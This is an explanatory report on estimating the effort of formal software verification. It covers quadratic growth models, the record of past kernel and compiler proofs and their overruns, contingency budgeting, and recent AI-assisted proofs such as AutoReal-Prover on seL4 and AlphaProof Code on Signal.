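The evidence for quadratic growth comes from *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015). The study covered six proofs totalling about 215,000 lines and 15,018 lemmas, which are intermediate statements that engineers prove separately and then use to prove others. Four of the proofs were about seL4. The other two were JinjaThreads, a formal account of a dialect of Java, and SATSolverVerification, a proof about a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true.

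The study measured a lemma's proof size as the number of lines needed to prove it and every lemma in the same project that it relies on, directly or indirectly. It measured statement size as the number of distinct definitions needed to state the lemma, including the definitions that those definitions use.

This count can make a simple lemma look complicated. Suppose a condition C takes about 300 definitions to state, and the lemma is "C is either true or false". An engineer can prove it in one step without knowing what C means. The researchers therefore also used an idealised statement size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. In this example, that reduces the size from about 300 to 2.

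A quadratic curve accounted for 15 to 85 per cent of the variation in proof size with the raw count, depending on the project, and 69 to 94 per cent with the idealised count. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted much worse, and a cubic curve fitted barely better. However, the idealised count comes from the finished proof, so nobody can calculate it before setting a budget. Klein and colleagues, who summarise all three studies in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, think an engineer could approximate it by leaving out obviously irrelevant definitions.

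The table gives Matichuk's results for the idealised count. The last two columns describe each project's main theorem.

| Proof | R² | Coefficient of the squared term | Definitions behind the main theorem | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 0.94 | 0.043 | 949 | 32,214 |
| seL4 first refinement | 0.80 | 0.017 | 1,746 | 67,856 |
| seL4 integrity | 0.89 | 0.0060 | 1,083 | 8,116 |
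| seL4 confidentiality | 0.73 | 0.0079 | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads | 0.69 | 0.12 | 453 | 39,821 |
| SATSolverVerification | 0.80 | 4.1 | 57 | 21,788 |

The curves have a similar shape but very different heights. For a statement that rests on 400 definitions, the fitted curves give about 660 lines of proof in the integrity project, 5,300 in the invariants project and 12,500 in JinjaThreads. A team can't use one project's curve to estimate the length of proofs in another, even when both are part of seL4.

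Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, using a public library of Isabelle proofs with 215 entries. R² was above 0.7 for only about 50 entries and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 50. The rest fitted worse or had too little data. Most of the best fits were software verification, which gives some support for using the result to budget for software. But even among the best fits, the largest coefficient was about 300 times the smallest, and they concluded that statement size alone cannot predict proof size.

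### From lemmas to whole systems

Together, the three results suggest that effort grows with the square of code size. Specifications grow in proportion to code, proofs with the square of the statement's size, and labour in proportion to proof size. Klein and colleagues draw this inference, but warn that the quantities differ between studies. Specification size is the number of lines for one kernel call in the comparison with code, but the number of definitions behind one statement in the lemma study. Matichuk argues that the number of definitions should also grow in proportion to code, but he did not measure this.

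Even when projects are measured the same way, a pattern among the lemmas of one project may not hold between projects. Lemmas in a project build on one another, so the curve shows how proof accumulates toward a single main theorem. The main theorems of different projects do not lie on one curve. The SAT solver theorem depends on 57 definitions and needs 21,788 lines of proof, while seL4's integrity theorem depends on 1,083 definitions and needs 8,116 lines.

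The study's counting method may also exaggerate the curve. The number of definitions in a project limits the size of a statement, but there is no such limit on the lines of proof behind it. Blanchette and colleagues found an extreme case in a project about a formal language, where most lemmas had nearly the same statement size, however long their proofs were, because each mentioned the definition of the whole language.

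There is still good reason to expect quadratic growth in some systems. Matichuk's explanation is that engineers must often prove n properties over k lines of code, which takes about n × k lines of proof. The cache coherence protocol that Tan and colleagues verified had this structure, with nearly 800 conditions and about 68 proof goals for each. If every new feature brings its own invariants, as interrupts did in seL4, n grows with k and the work grows with the square of the system's size. If the list of properties is fixed, as it is for memory safety, only k grows and the work is closer to linear.

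Comparing whole systems gives a more direct test, though few projects have published the necessary figures. Heiser collected some in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. The table estimates the proof size of other systems by scaling seL4's 165,000 lines of hand-written proof, first in proportion to code size, then to the square of code size, and finally to the square of specification size. SeKVM is a verified hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. All figures in the table are in thousands of lines.

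| System | Code | Specification | Actual proof | Linear in code | Quadratic in code | Quadratic in specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 74 | 33 | 20 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 126 | 96 | 13 |
| Ironclad (automatic prover) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 136 | 112 | 84 |
| Unnamed Rust system (automatic prover) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 89 | 48 | 36 |
| Smaller unnamed Rust system (automatic prover) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

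For the two systems whose engineers wrote proofs by hand, assuming that proof size grows with the square of code size gives the closest estimates overall. Heiser would put little weight on this because he objects to comparing proof size with code size. He prefers to use specification size, which gives a good estimate for SeKVM but only a seventh of the actual proof size for CertiKOS. With so few systems, either match could be luck.

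CompCert is evidence against the quadratic model. Between 2009 and 2016, its code grew from about 5,900 lines to about 14,000, and its total labour doubled from 3 person-years to 6. The quadratic model predicts about 17 person-years for the larger version. These figures are rough, but not rough enough to explain a gap of 11 person-years. CompCert's developers expanded it largely by adding compiler passes and support for more processors, which they could verify without revising most of the earlier proofs.

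### Modules with narrow interfaces

CompCert's record suggests that splitting a system into modules can keep proof effort from growing with the square of its size. Heiser calculates that if effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and a system is split into k equal modules, each module takes 1/k² of the effort the undivided system would, so all k together take 1/k.

If a system ten times seL4's size has more modules rather than larger ones, the quadratic model's estimate of the effort falls from 1,100 person-years to 110, the same as the linear model's. A cost per line from a finished project can then remain valid at any size, even if effort grows quadratically within each module.

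Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified. Modules are rarely equal, and their specifications usually add up to more than the specification of the whole system, because each must also describe the behaviour its module relies on from other modules. If the total is 20 per cent longer, the 110 person-years become 158. Someone also has to prove that the modules work together. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If most pairs interact, the work of combining them grows with the square of the number of modules and the saving disappears. The interfaces therefore have to be narrow, so that each module relies on only a few facts about a few others.

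Heiser doubts that modularity would make seL4 itself cheaper to verify. He describes a microkernel, half-jokingly, as what remains after its designers have taken out everything easy to separate. He adds that the more modular kernels he has seen, though supposedly similar, all give up some generality or performance.

When budgeting for a large system, how the code is divided into modules matters more than the total number of lines. A funder can reasonably use a past price per line if no module is much larger than the systems that price came from, and if the budget covers combining the modules separately. For closely connected code beyond that size, the past price is better treated as a minimum.

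### Code generated together with its proof

Another way to limit the growth is to have people prove fewer properties. Klein and colleagues explain how the Cogent language does this. Its compiler turns a program into C code, a formal description of the program in Isabelle, and a proof that the C code matches the description. Engineers then only have to prove properties of the description, which is much simpler than C.

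Cogent requires a program to use each changeable piece of data exactly once, so two parts of the program can't both hold a reference to the same memory. That rules out many of the faults that seL4's engineers had to exclude with invariants. When the seL4 group verified two operations of BilbyFs, its Cogent file system, it didn't have to prove that objects in memory don't overlap or that references point to valid objects. The remaining invariants were about files, such as the rule that no link points to a missing file.

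Cogent limits what programmers can write. It had no loops or recursion when Klein and colleagues described it, and it can't express data structures with circular references. Programmers put such code in a C library that somebody has to verify by hand, though several file systems can share it. According to Heiser's 2016 post on microkerneldude, rewriting seL4 in Cogent would have forced much of the kernel into such libraries and defeated the purpose. Cogent therefore helps most with software that is already modular.

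Heiser's figures for the two operations (0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against seL4's 1.4) imply a saving of nearly 60 per cent, but Klein and colleagues claim only a third to a half because the file system's proof was incomplete. The small sample makes the comparison harder still. If the quadratic model held down to 500 lines, seL4's rate at that size would be about 0.08, and Cogent would appear to take seven times as much effort per line as C. That is implausible, and it is more likely that small proofs need start-up work that a pure quadratic leaves out. The two operations also depend on invariants about the whole file system.

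The proofs for those two operations give no sign that Cogent keeps effort from growing faster than code size. One operation had 200 lines of code and 1,800 lines of proof, and the other had 300 and 5,700, which is 1.5 times as much code and more than three times as much proof. Two operations are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that Cogent reduces the effort needed at a given size more than it changes how effort grows with size.

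### Whether machine-written proofs follow the same pattern

The two studies that measured proofs, from 2014 and 2015, covered only proofs that people wrote in Isabelle. Heiser notes that nobody has shown the quadratic relation for automatic provers, but he expects it to hold because it comes from the program. In his figures, two of the three systems with automatic provers needed far less hand-written proof than any of the scalings from seL4 would imply. The smallest needed more than the quadratic scalings imply. Heiser suspects this is because effort that is fixed or grows linearly dominates in a system that small.

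AI-written proofs would probably leave some of these relations unchanged. The length of a specification relative to its code doesn't depend on who writes the proof, and neither does the number of combinations of invariant and operation that have to be checked. But AI can change the labour each combination takes. In seL4 most combinations were easy and a few, such as those involving deletion, were very hard. If AI handles all the easy ones, human effort will depend on how quickly the number of hard ones grows, which nobody has measured.

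The link between proof length and labour is the least likely to hold when AI writes the proofs. A person who writes twice as many lines usually works about twice as long. With AI, the cost also includes failed attempts, which add no lines to the finished proof, so a short proof that took a thousand attempts may cost more than a long routine one.

### The missing measurements

No formula will predict verification effort for every program. Matichuk notes that a program of a few lines can encode Fermat's Last Theorem, which took over 350 years to prove, while a program with 100,000 complicated lines is trivial to verify if it stops before reaching any of them. But most software that people want to verify is unlike either example, so better records could still make useful estimates possible.

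Klein and colleagues in the seL4 group recommend logging effort separately for each function, which the seL4 team did not do, so that labour, code and proof can be matched to the same piece of the system. They also want several large projects analysed in the same way, and an early project forecast compared with the result. Jeffery, Staples and colleagues (2015) listed basic measurements that projects could collect. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* page mentions more than thirty open research questions, but its last milestone dates from February 2015.

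A rough experiment could show whether the linear or the quadratic model is closer. One team could verify the same kind of property, with the same tools, in systems of 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 lines. Effort would rise tenfold from the smallest system to the largest under the linear model and a hundredfold under the quadratic one, so even records that were wrong by half would be accurate enough. Such an experiment used to be far too expensive, but AI agents could make it affordable. The same agent could also start each system without having learned from the last, which a human team can't do. The team would have to record computing costs, including those of failed attempts, and every hour that people spent helping.

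## How verification projects have kept to their plans

Any formula for proof effort, linear or quadratic, applies only to finished proofs, and many verification projects never finished theirs. People commonly use "overrun" for three different outcomes: a project spends more than it planned, stops with part of the proof undone, or narrows its goal and proves something smaller. A financial reserve covers overspending, but it may not help a team that can't see how to finish. A team that narrows its goal may still end on time and within budget.

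Few verification projects published a plan against which overspending could be measured. Their retrospective accounts are much clearer about what the projects left unproved.

### Secure operating systems before 1990

UCLA Secure Unix was a 1970s attempt to build and verify a kernel for a minicomputer. Klein and colleagues report that the team finished 90 per cent of the specification and 20 per cent of the implementation proofs in 5 person-years. The project stopped before the work was complete. The team's 1980 report doesn't give a starting date, and no budget is known, so we can't tell whether the project overspent.

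The team looks much closer to finishing by one percentage than by the other. On seL4, the specifications took 0.5 person-years and the proofs about the kernel took 11. If labour on the UCLA project was divided in the same proportions, the project was only 23 per cent complete and would have taken about 22 person-years in total. A manager who tracked progress by the specification would have expected to finish soon. The UCLA team found the code proofs painful and tedious, and advised others to wait for better tools.

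The research institute SRI designed the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) from 1973 to 1980, with related work to 1983 (Neumann and Feiertag 2003, *PSOS Revisited*). The design had 17 layers, each with a formal specification, and the bottom seven were meant for hardware. The team carried out only some simple illustrative proofs, and Neumann and Feiertag write that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system. But they describe the project as a design effort, and "provably" meant that the method showed how somebody could do the proofs, so the lack of substantial implementation proofs may not have broken any plan.

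Another project used PSOS's design method under a contract with written requirements. KSOS was a secure replacement for the Unix operating system, built for the US Department of Defense. Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981) sets out what the contract demanded and what the company delivered:

| Goal | In the contract's requirements? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
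| Prove that the kernel's specification obeys a model of military security | Yes | Done |
| Run at least half as fast as Unix | Yes | Missed |
| Prove that the code matches the specification | No | Trivial demonstrations only |

The proof about the specification was largely automatic. A tool generated about 1,800 statements from the specification, and a prover processed them overnight. This exposed several subtle security flaws. The company also developed tools for proofs about the code, but went no further than demonstrations "for budgetary reasons". This still met the contract, which required proof only at the design level.

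Much of the trouble came from tools that had worked in research but failed on a full system. The kernel was written in Modula, whose compiler could not compile parts of a program separately, so the team had to enlarge nearly every stage of the process to handle the whole kernel at once. Every language tool the project used needed some modification.

KIT, from the late 1980s, was the only kernel of this period with a finished implementation proof. It had 320 lines of assembly, and Klein and colleagues describe it as highly idealised.

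### Attempts after 2000

VFiasco began in November 2001 with a harder target. *Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel* (Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes the project's aim as verifying an existing kernel, L4/Fiasco, directly. That kernel was written in C++, so the team first had to define formally what the relevant parts of C++ mean. A later project, Robin, applied the approach to another kernel and ended in April 2008 with about 70 per cent of a high-level specification. According to Klein and colleagues, the two projects produced a precise model of a large part of C++ but did not verify any substantial part of a kernel.

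The designers of another kernel, Coyotos, planned to avoid such difficulties by first inventing a cleaner programming language. The project was cut short before they published any proof about the kernel.

The German government gave the Verisoft project €14.8 million for four years, ending in 2007. The project aimed to prove a single theorem about a whole computer, from the processor's logic gates through the compiler and operating system to an email program. In 2008, after the scheduled end, proof assistants had checked about 75 per cent of the proofs in the public part of the project. Those proofs had taken an estimated 30 person-years. If the remaining quarter took proportionate effort, the total would be 40 person-years. The €14.8 million also paid for confidential work with industry, so it doesn't show how much the public proofs cost.

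Verisoft missed its deadline even though its developers had made the task easier in other ways. They chose a processor that few people use, and they accepted a kernel about a hundred times slower than usual to simplify the proofs.

Verisoft's successor, Verisoft XT, is the clearest case of a narrowed goal. The project gave up on verifying Microsoft's Hyper-V, which has about twelve times as much code as seL4, and settled for a small model hypervisor. The work still produced methods for verifying multicore programs and hypervisor memory management. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Bormer, Blasum and colleagues, 2012) cites Verisoft XT, alongside the seL4 proof, as evidence that people can verify large, complex systems. Anyone who collects costs from the literature could easily record the small hypervisor as a success and miss that the project had given up on Hyper-V.

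### Forecasts for seL4, CompCert and the Kepler conjecture

In 2005, before the project started, Tuch, Klein and Heiser of the seL4 team estimated in *OS Verification -- Now!* that verifying the L4 kernel would take about 20 person-years, including tool development. They had just completed a pilot on the most complex part of the kernel, about 5 per cent of its source code, which took 1.5 person-years. Scaling that up in proportion gives 30 person-years, but they had reason to expect less because the pilot included time spent trying out alternatives, choosing a method and writing papers.

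The correctness proof took 20.5 person-years by the 2014 accounts, 2.5 per cent more than the forecast of 20. The older total of 25 person-years, which includes exploratory work, would make the overrun 25 per cent. Both overruns are small for a project with so little precedent. However, the forecast was for L4, and the team instead verified seL4, a new kernel it designed with the proof in mind. The forecast was accurate partly because the team could change what it was verifying.

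The team was less accurate about dates. In 2008 it expected to finish by the end of that year, but it completed the proof in July 2009, as Klein announced soon afterwards in *Correct OS kernel?*. The seven-month delay was about 16 per cent of the time planned from April 2005. But the team set this date after finishing the first refinement proof, when it expected to need well under another year, so the remaining work took roughly twice as long as expected.

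The effort for that first refinement also rose after the team had declared it complete, from 5 person-years in 2008 to 8 in the final accounts. About one of the three extra person-years came from reply capabilities, which the team added to the kernel after finishing the proof. A planner who had used the 2008 figure for a similar proof would have allowed nearly 40 per cent too little effort.

In his accounts of CompCert, Leroy reports the labour already spent but does not compare it with an earlier target, so readers cannot tell from them whether the compiler was late or over budget.

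The best-known forecast for a large proof is Thomas Hales's estimate that a machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture would need about 20 years of work. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales proved it in 1998 using long computer calculations that referees could not fully check. He made the estimate in 2003, when he started the Flyspeck project to produce the machine-checked proof. The team announced completion in August 2014, after eleven and a half years.

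Hales estimated that Flyspeck would take 20 person-years of labour, and the project took eleven and a half years. That doesn't show it finished early, because fewer than two people working full-time could do 20 person-years of work in that time. The paper reporting the proof has 22 authors, and judging the estimate would require a count of the hours they and others worked. Flyspeck does show that a team can finish an unusually large proof without narrowing its goal when the theorem is fixed from the start.

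### What the average of finished projects leaves out

Published costs per line leave out nearly all failed attempts. Suppose five teams each try to verify a kernel of the same size, with the following made-up results.

| Project | Person-years spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | Finished |
| B | 20 | Finished |
| C | 24 | Finished |
| D | 15 | Abandoned |
| E | 25 | Abandoned |

Only A, B and C publish their effort, which averages 20 person-years. But the five teams together spent 100 person-years to produce three verified kernels, or about 33 per kernel. The published average is 40 per cent lower than that.

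In this example, a funder should also expect a single attempt to take 20 person-years, because the abandoned projects took as much effort on average as the finished ones. The published figure therefore matches the average effort per attempt but leaves out the two-in-five chance of getting no proof. If D and E had each used 30 person-years before being abandoned, the average attempt would have taken 24, and the published figure would be too low even for a single attempt.

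More generally, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, F the average cost of a successful attempt and A the average cost of a failed one. A funder who keeps trying until a proof is finished should expect to pay

F + A × (1 − p)/p

if every attempt has the same chance. With p = 0.6 and both costs at 20, this gives 33 person-years again.

Nobody has a good estimate of p. Of the ten operating-system projects described here (the four before 1990, the five from VFiasco to Verisoft XT, and seL4), only KIT and seL4 ended with a complete proof of the kernel's code. That rate, one in five, is too pessimistic as a forecast, because some of the ten never set out to prove all their code, several were mainly research into methods, and teams have since completed other kernels, such as mC2. But the list is drawn from publications, so it leaves out attempts that nobody wrote about.

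Unfinished projects also lower the recorded cost of finished ones. The seL4 team reasoned about C code using a verification environment that Norbert Schirmer had developed in the Verisoft project, and seL4's 22.7 person-years do not include the labour of building it. Some of Verisoft's funding therefore benefited seL4, but a funder in a new field without such tools would have to pay for their development.

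### Whether the tools of the day explain the failures

Some of these histories may no longer matter, because proof tools have improved enormously since the 1970s. Tools were rudimentary then, and the one used at UCLA could not handle pointers, the references to memory on which most kernels depend. The editorial *Operating System Verification* describes verifying an operating system as a hard problem and counts UCLA, PSOS and KIT among the early efforts that fell short. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues list a dozen large machine-checked proofs, including seL4, CompCert and the Kepler conjecture, and write that many people had believed such results infeasible five years earlier.

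Judging by the dates, older tools could explain the results of the 1970s projects but not those of the later ones. VFiasco, Robin, Verisoft and Verisoft XT all ran between 2001 and the early 2010s, while the seL4 team was planning or carrying out its proof. Verisoft and the seL4 team even shared Isabelle and much of the technology for reasoning about code, so their results cannot have differed because one of them was limited to an earlier generation of tools.

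Their choice of target explains more. VFiasco set out to verify an existing kernel written in a difficult language, Verisoft a whole computer, and Verisoft XT a commercial product many times larger than any kernel with a finished proof. The seL4 team had a small kernel that it could change whenever the proof got stuck. KIT fits the same pattern, since it succeeded with 1980s tools on a deliberately tiny kernel.

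If AI makes proof easier, projects the size of seL4 should fail less often. But the overall failure rate might not fall, because teams may use the new tools to attempt projects as large as the Hyper-V verification.

### Overruns in ordinary software projects

With so few forecasts for verification, a planner has to use overrun figures from ordinary software. In a peer-reviewed paper, *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003), Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen found that 60 to 80 per cent of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was 30 to 40 per cent. They contrast this average with the much higher 89 per cent in a widely quoted report by the Standish Group, a consultancy.

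By that standard, the seL4 team's labour forecast was better than usual. One project is too little evidence that verification is more predictable than other software work, especially since other verification projects had no published forecast or did not finish. An average cost overrun is also a poor guide to abandoned projects, which have no final cost for the full job.

A funder with a single project should consider more than the average overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), which was also peer-reviewed. Most overruns were fairly small, but a few were extreme, and these were much more common than a bell curve would predict. A reserve of 40 per cent would not cover them.

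### A contingency that a planner could defend

The right reserve depends on whether the estimate is a forecast or a record of past work. Overrun statistics compare a final cost with a forecast, so they apply to figures such as the seL4 team's forecast of 8 person-years for a second kernel. Adding 40 per cent raises that to 11.2, still less than the 13.7 person-years recorded for the first kernel, excluding its general tools. The recorded figure already includes the effort spent on the first project's mistakes, so adding 40 per cent to it would count some of that effort twice.

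For a similar kernel, designed for proof by a team with suitable tools and experience, a planner could therefore budget 8 person-years and hold about 70 per cent more in reserve, enough to cover the recorded effort.

Percentages of this kind don't account for the chance that the proof is never finished. The table below uses the formula from the five-project example to give the expected cost of obtaining one finished proof, as a multiple of the cost of a successful attempt. This multiple depends heavily on how soon the funder stops a failing attempt.

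| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Failures cost as much as a success | Failures stop at half that cost | Failures stop at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

The chances are judgements, because the histories are too few and too varied to calculate them from. Still, the table shows why a pilot is worth running. The L4 pilot took 1.5 person-years, or 7.5 per cent of the effort forecast for the whole project, and covered the most complex part of the kernel. The UCLA team would have learned very little about the proofs ahead from a pilot limited to writing specifications. Even a good pilot won't catch every failure, because some difficulties appear only when the parts have to fit together.

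Suppose a funder wants a proof of an existing 10,000-line component whose code the team can't freely change. At 1.6 person-years per thousand lines, the upper end of the range from past projects, a successful attempt would take 16 person-years. If each attempt has an even chance of success and failures become clear only at the end, one finished proof takes 32 person-years on average. If a pilot reveals every failure after a tenth of the work, the average is 17.6. A planner could reasonably ask for 16 person-years with another 16 in reserve, release about 1.6 for a pilot on the hardest part, and commit the rest only if the pilot succeeds.

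The plan should also include a smaller result still worth having, such as a proof of one security property, and state its cost separately. Similarly, KSOS's contract required proof of the design but not of the code. If the team later has to narrow its goal, the funder will know what the remaining money is supposed to buy.

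## What AI provers have achieved on real systems code, and at what price

Planners who want to cut these budgets because they expect AI to write the proofs need evidence from real systems code. By November 2026 there was a fair amount, including a several-million-line proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Most of this evidence shows what AI can prove once people have prepared the task. Researchers have published much less about how long the preparation took or what the computing cost.

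### Proving seL4's theorems again

seL4's proofs are public, so researchers can hide one, ask a model to supply it and see whether Isabelle accepts the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, did this with 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4's proofs. Their model, AutoReal-Prover, proved 51.67 per cent of them, or 341. It has 7 billion parameters, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers without paying a fee for each attempt.

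In the best earlier result cited, GPT-4 proved 27.06 per cent of 340 selected seL4 theorems. The neuro-symbolic system that reached 77.6 per cent was tested on yet another selection, so these percentages don't measure progress exactly.

One theorem AutoReal-Prover proved is that every capability (seL4's permission token) returned by a certain lookup function has a matching entry in the kernel's tables. The model was given the theorem statement, the function's definition and a helper lemma about working through a list item by item. It wrote a script that expanded the definition and carried the property through the list, and Isabelle accepted the proof. In the original project, someone first had to realise the theorem was needed, state it correctly and prove the helper lemma.

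Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on seL4 itself, using about 200,000 steps from the existing proofs, each with a generated explanation. They held back the steps from the test theorems, but the model could still learn from neighbouring proofs, which often follow the same patterns. A team verifying a new kernel would have no such proofs to train on.

AutoReal-Prover did about as well on three security projects outside seL4, proving 53.88 per cent of 451 theorems. This suggests it learned more than the habits of one group of proof engineers. But these projects' proofs are public too, and the base model may have seen them during its original training.

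### New proofs, with people setting them up

Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used AI to produce a new proof, formalising and verifying the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may refer to the same data. The project took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's Claude repaired proofs, copied patterns from one case to another and handled routine cases. New proof strategies still needed human insight, and working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

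Without AI, the same work would have taken an estimated five to six months, which implies a four- to fivefold speedup. But that estimate assumes a rate of about 80,000 or more lines a year, at least five times that of seL4's engineers. At their rate, the 39,000 lines would have taken 2.6 person-years, and the speedup would be more than twentyfold. The four- to fivefold figure is more trustworthy because it compares the same person on the same problem.

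*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives two figures that suggest a far larger saving, but it warns that they aren't comparable. An agent called CryptoProver took 11.4 hours to verify a cryptographic library for which the developers had reported a five-month effort. The five months are calendar time, and nobody counted the hours worked. The 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent writing the contracts (specifications of what each public function must do), supplying a trusted library, dividing the task into parts and choosing the order in which to prove them.

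Microsoft is using AI in a similar way on SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn an algorithm's published standard into a formal specification, a tool called Aeneas turns the Rust code into a model in Lean, and AI agents help prove that the two match. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of verification from scratch at "a few dollars per line of Rust code", though the cost varied widely with the algorithm and the AI model. The engineers also had to build Lean automation and write detailed prompts to keep the generated proofs to a manageable length, and only 14 proofs exceeded 500 lines.

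These projects had an advantage that many others lack, because a cryptographic standard already defines the correct output. But a specification can still misstate the standard. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote the specifications, code and proofs for security software in SPARK, and a person reviewed the specifications against the standards. The developers also connected their programs to established ones such as OpenSSH. A program that departs from the standard will probably fail to communicate with one that follows it. The agents' own tests offer less protection, since an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both the code and the tests.

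### How AlphaProof Code verified Signal

The largest result comes from Google. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. WhatsApp and Google Messages base their encryption on the same protocol.

A Signal conversation starts with a handshake called PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even when one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the two exchange messages. The proofs show that the handshake keeps its key secret and that each person is communicating with the right partner. They also cover forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (later messages become secret again once the thief has lost access).

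Researchers often prove such properties about a mathematical description of a protocol, but a programmer can still introduce a flaw when implementing it, for example by keeping a key that the program should have deleted. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead connected the security properties to the compiled instructions that the processor executes, so their result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

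Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the order of work. People set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs. Agents then defined in Lean how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave, and what each instruction does in AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors. After that, people and agents wrote the specifications for libsignal. About 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million, about four-fifths of the proof, connect that reasoning to the individual machine instructions.

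Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, had to confirm that each one met a specification people had approved, so people didn't have to read the 6.5 million lines, which they could not have done. The proofs depend on the specifications and the definitions of the processor, about 26,000 lines that Lean can't confirm are correct.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) adds that human experts reviewed every specification, and that agents audited the finished work and marked 1 per cent of the codebase for people to look at again. If the codebase means all 6.5 million lines, that is 65,000 lines. The paper has nine authors. Over four weeks they would have had about 180 working days between them, so they would have had to review about 360 lines per person per day.

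The team also tested whether its specifications could distinguish good code from bad. In an isolated copy of the code, it restored two real bugs that Signal had fixed long before. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might mean only that the agents gave up too early. Some press accounts reported only the weaker claim that the old versions could not pass verification. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew what they were when it chose them.

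### What the Signal proof covers

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof concerns a harness, a small program built around the libsignal library to exercise it. The harness covers only part of what libsignal does, namely one-to-one sessions and messages. The proof also excludes the rest of the Signal app, so it does not rule out malicious code that copies messages before the app encrypts them.

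The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic operations beneath the protocol work correctly. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, contracts and assumptions represent these operations, and the team compiled the program for Linux on AArch64. The SymCrypt proofs concern operations of this kind, so verification projects like these two could complement each other, though Signal uses a different library.

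Proving theorems about a harness has become a popular way to get a specification with little effort. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from the harnesses projects already maintain for fuzzing (running software on large numbers of random inputs). It turns each harness into the theorem that the compiled program never crashes, so nobody has to write a new specification, and an agent proves the theorem in Rocq. However, a harness may call a library's functions in only one order, and a theorem about that order does not cover the others. *Pre-QED* warns that a "verified" label on such a library can give false assurance. It proposes broader harnesses and offers them to AI provers as open challenges. Signal's harness came with security properties much more demanding than the absence of crashes, but users of the result have the same reason to ask which calls it includes.

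Google's team also had earlier work to draw on. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of the code that protects Signal's ongoing key changes against quantum computers. Signal's engineers run those proofs automatically and get an error whenever a code change breaks an expected invariant. In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and Lean FRO launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the whole protocol and app in Lean. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*, says the researchers acknowledged a head start from this kind of work. Signal's chief technology officer said the earlier proofs covered smaller portions of the code.

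### Four weeks of work and no published cost

The verification took four weeks. If all nine authors had worked on it full-time, that would be about 0.7 person-years, or $210,000 at an illustrative $300,000 per person-year. The true figure could be lower, since some authors probably had other duties, or higher, since the four weeks may leave out time spent building AlphaProof Code and other people may have helped.

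Tom's Hardware compared the Signal verification with seL4, which it said took twenty years to prove, and CompCert, which it said took six, but those figures are person-years. The work on seL4 and its proof lasted a little over four calendar years, about 55 times as long as the Signal verification. Twenty calendar years would be 260 times as long. In labour, seL4 took 20.5 person-years and the Signal verification an estimated 0.7, a ratio of about 29. That ratio leaves out computing and doesn't adjust for any difference in difficulty between a kernel and a messaging protocol.

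The size of the proof is no better as a guide. At the rate of seL4's engineers, 6.5 million lines would take about 430 person-years, but a human team would look for general lemmas to shorten the work, while an agent can repeat itself. The published totals also differ. The summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which announced the result, gives "over three million lines", about half the paper's number.

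Infobae and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* both report that Google did the work for Signal free of charge and would not disclose what it cost. If computing cost one cent per line of finished proof, the bill would be $65,000, and at one dollar per line it would be $6.5 million. Human labour would be the main expense at the lower figure, and the higher figure would exceed the cost of seL4 and its proof.

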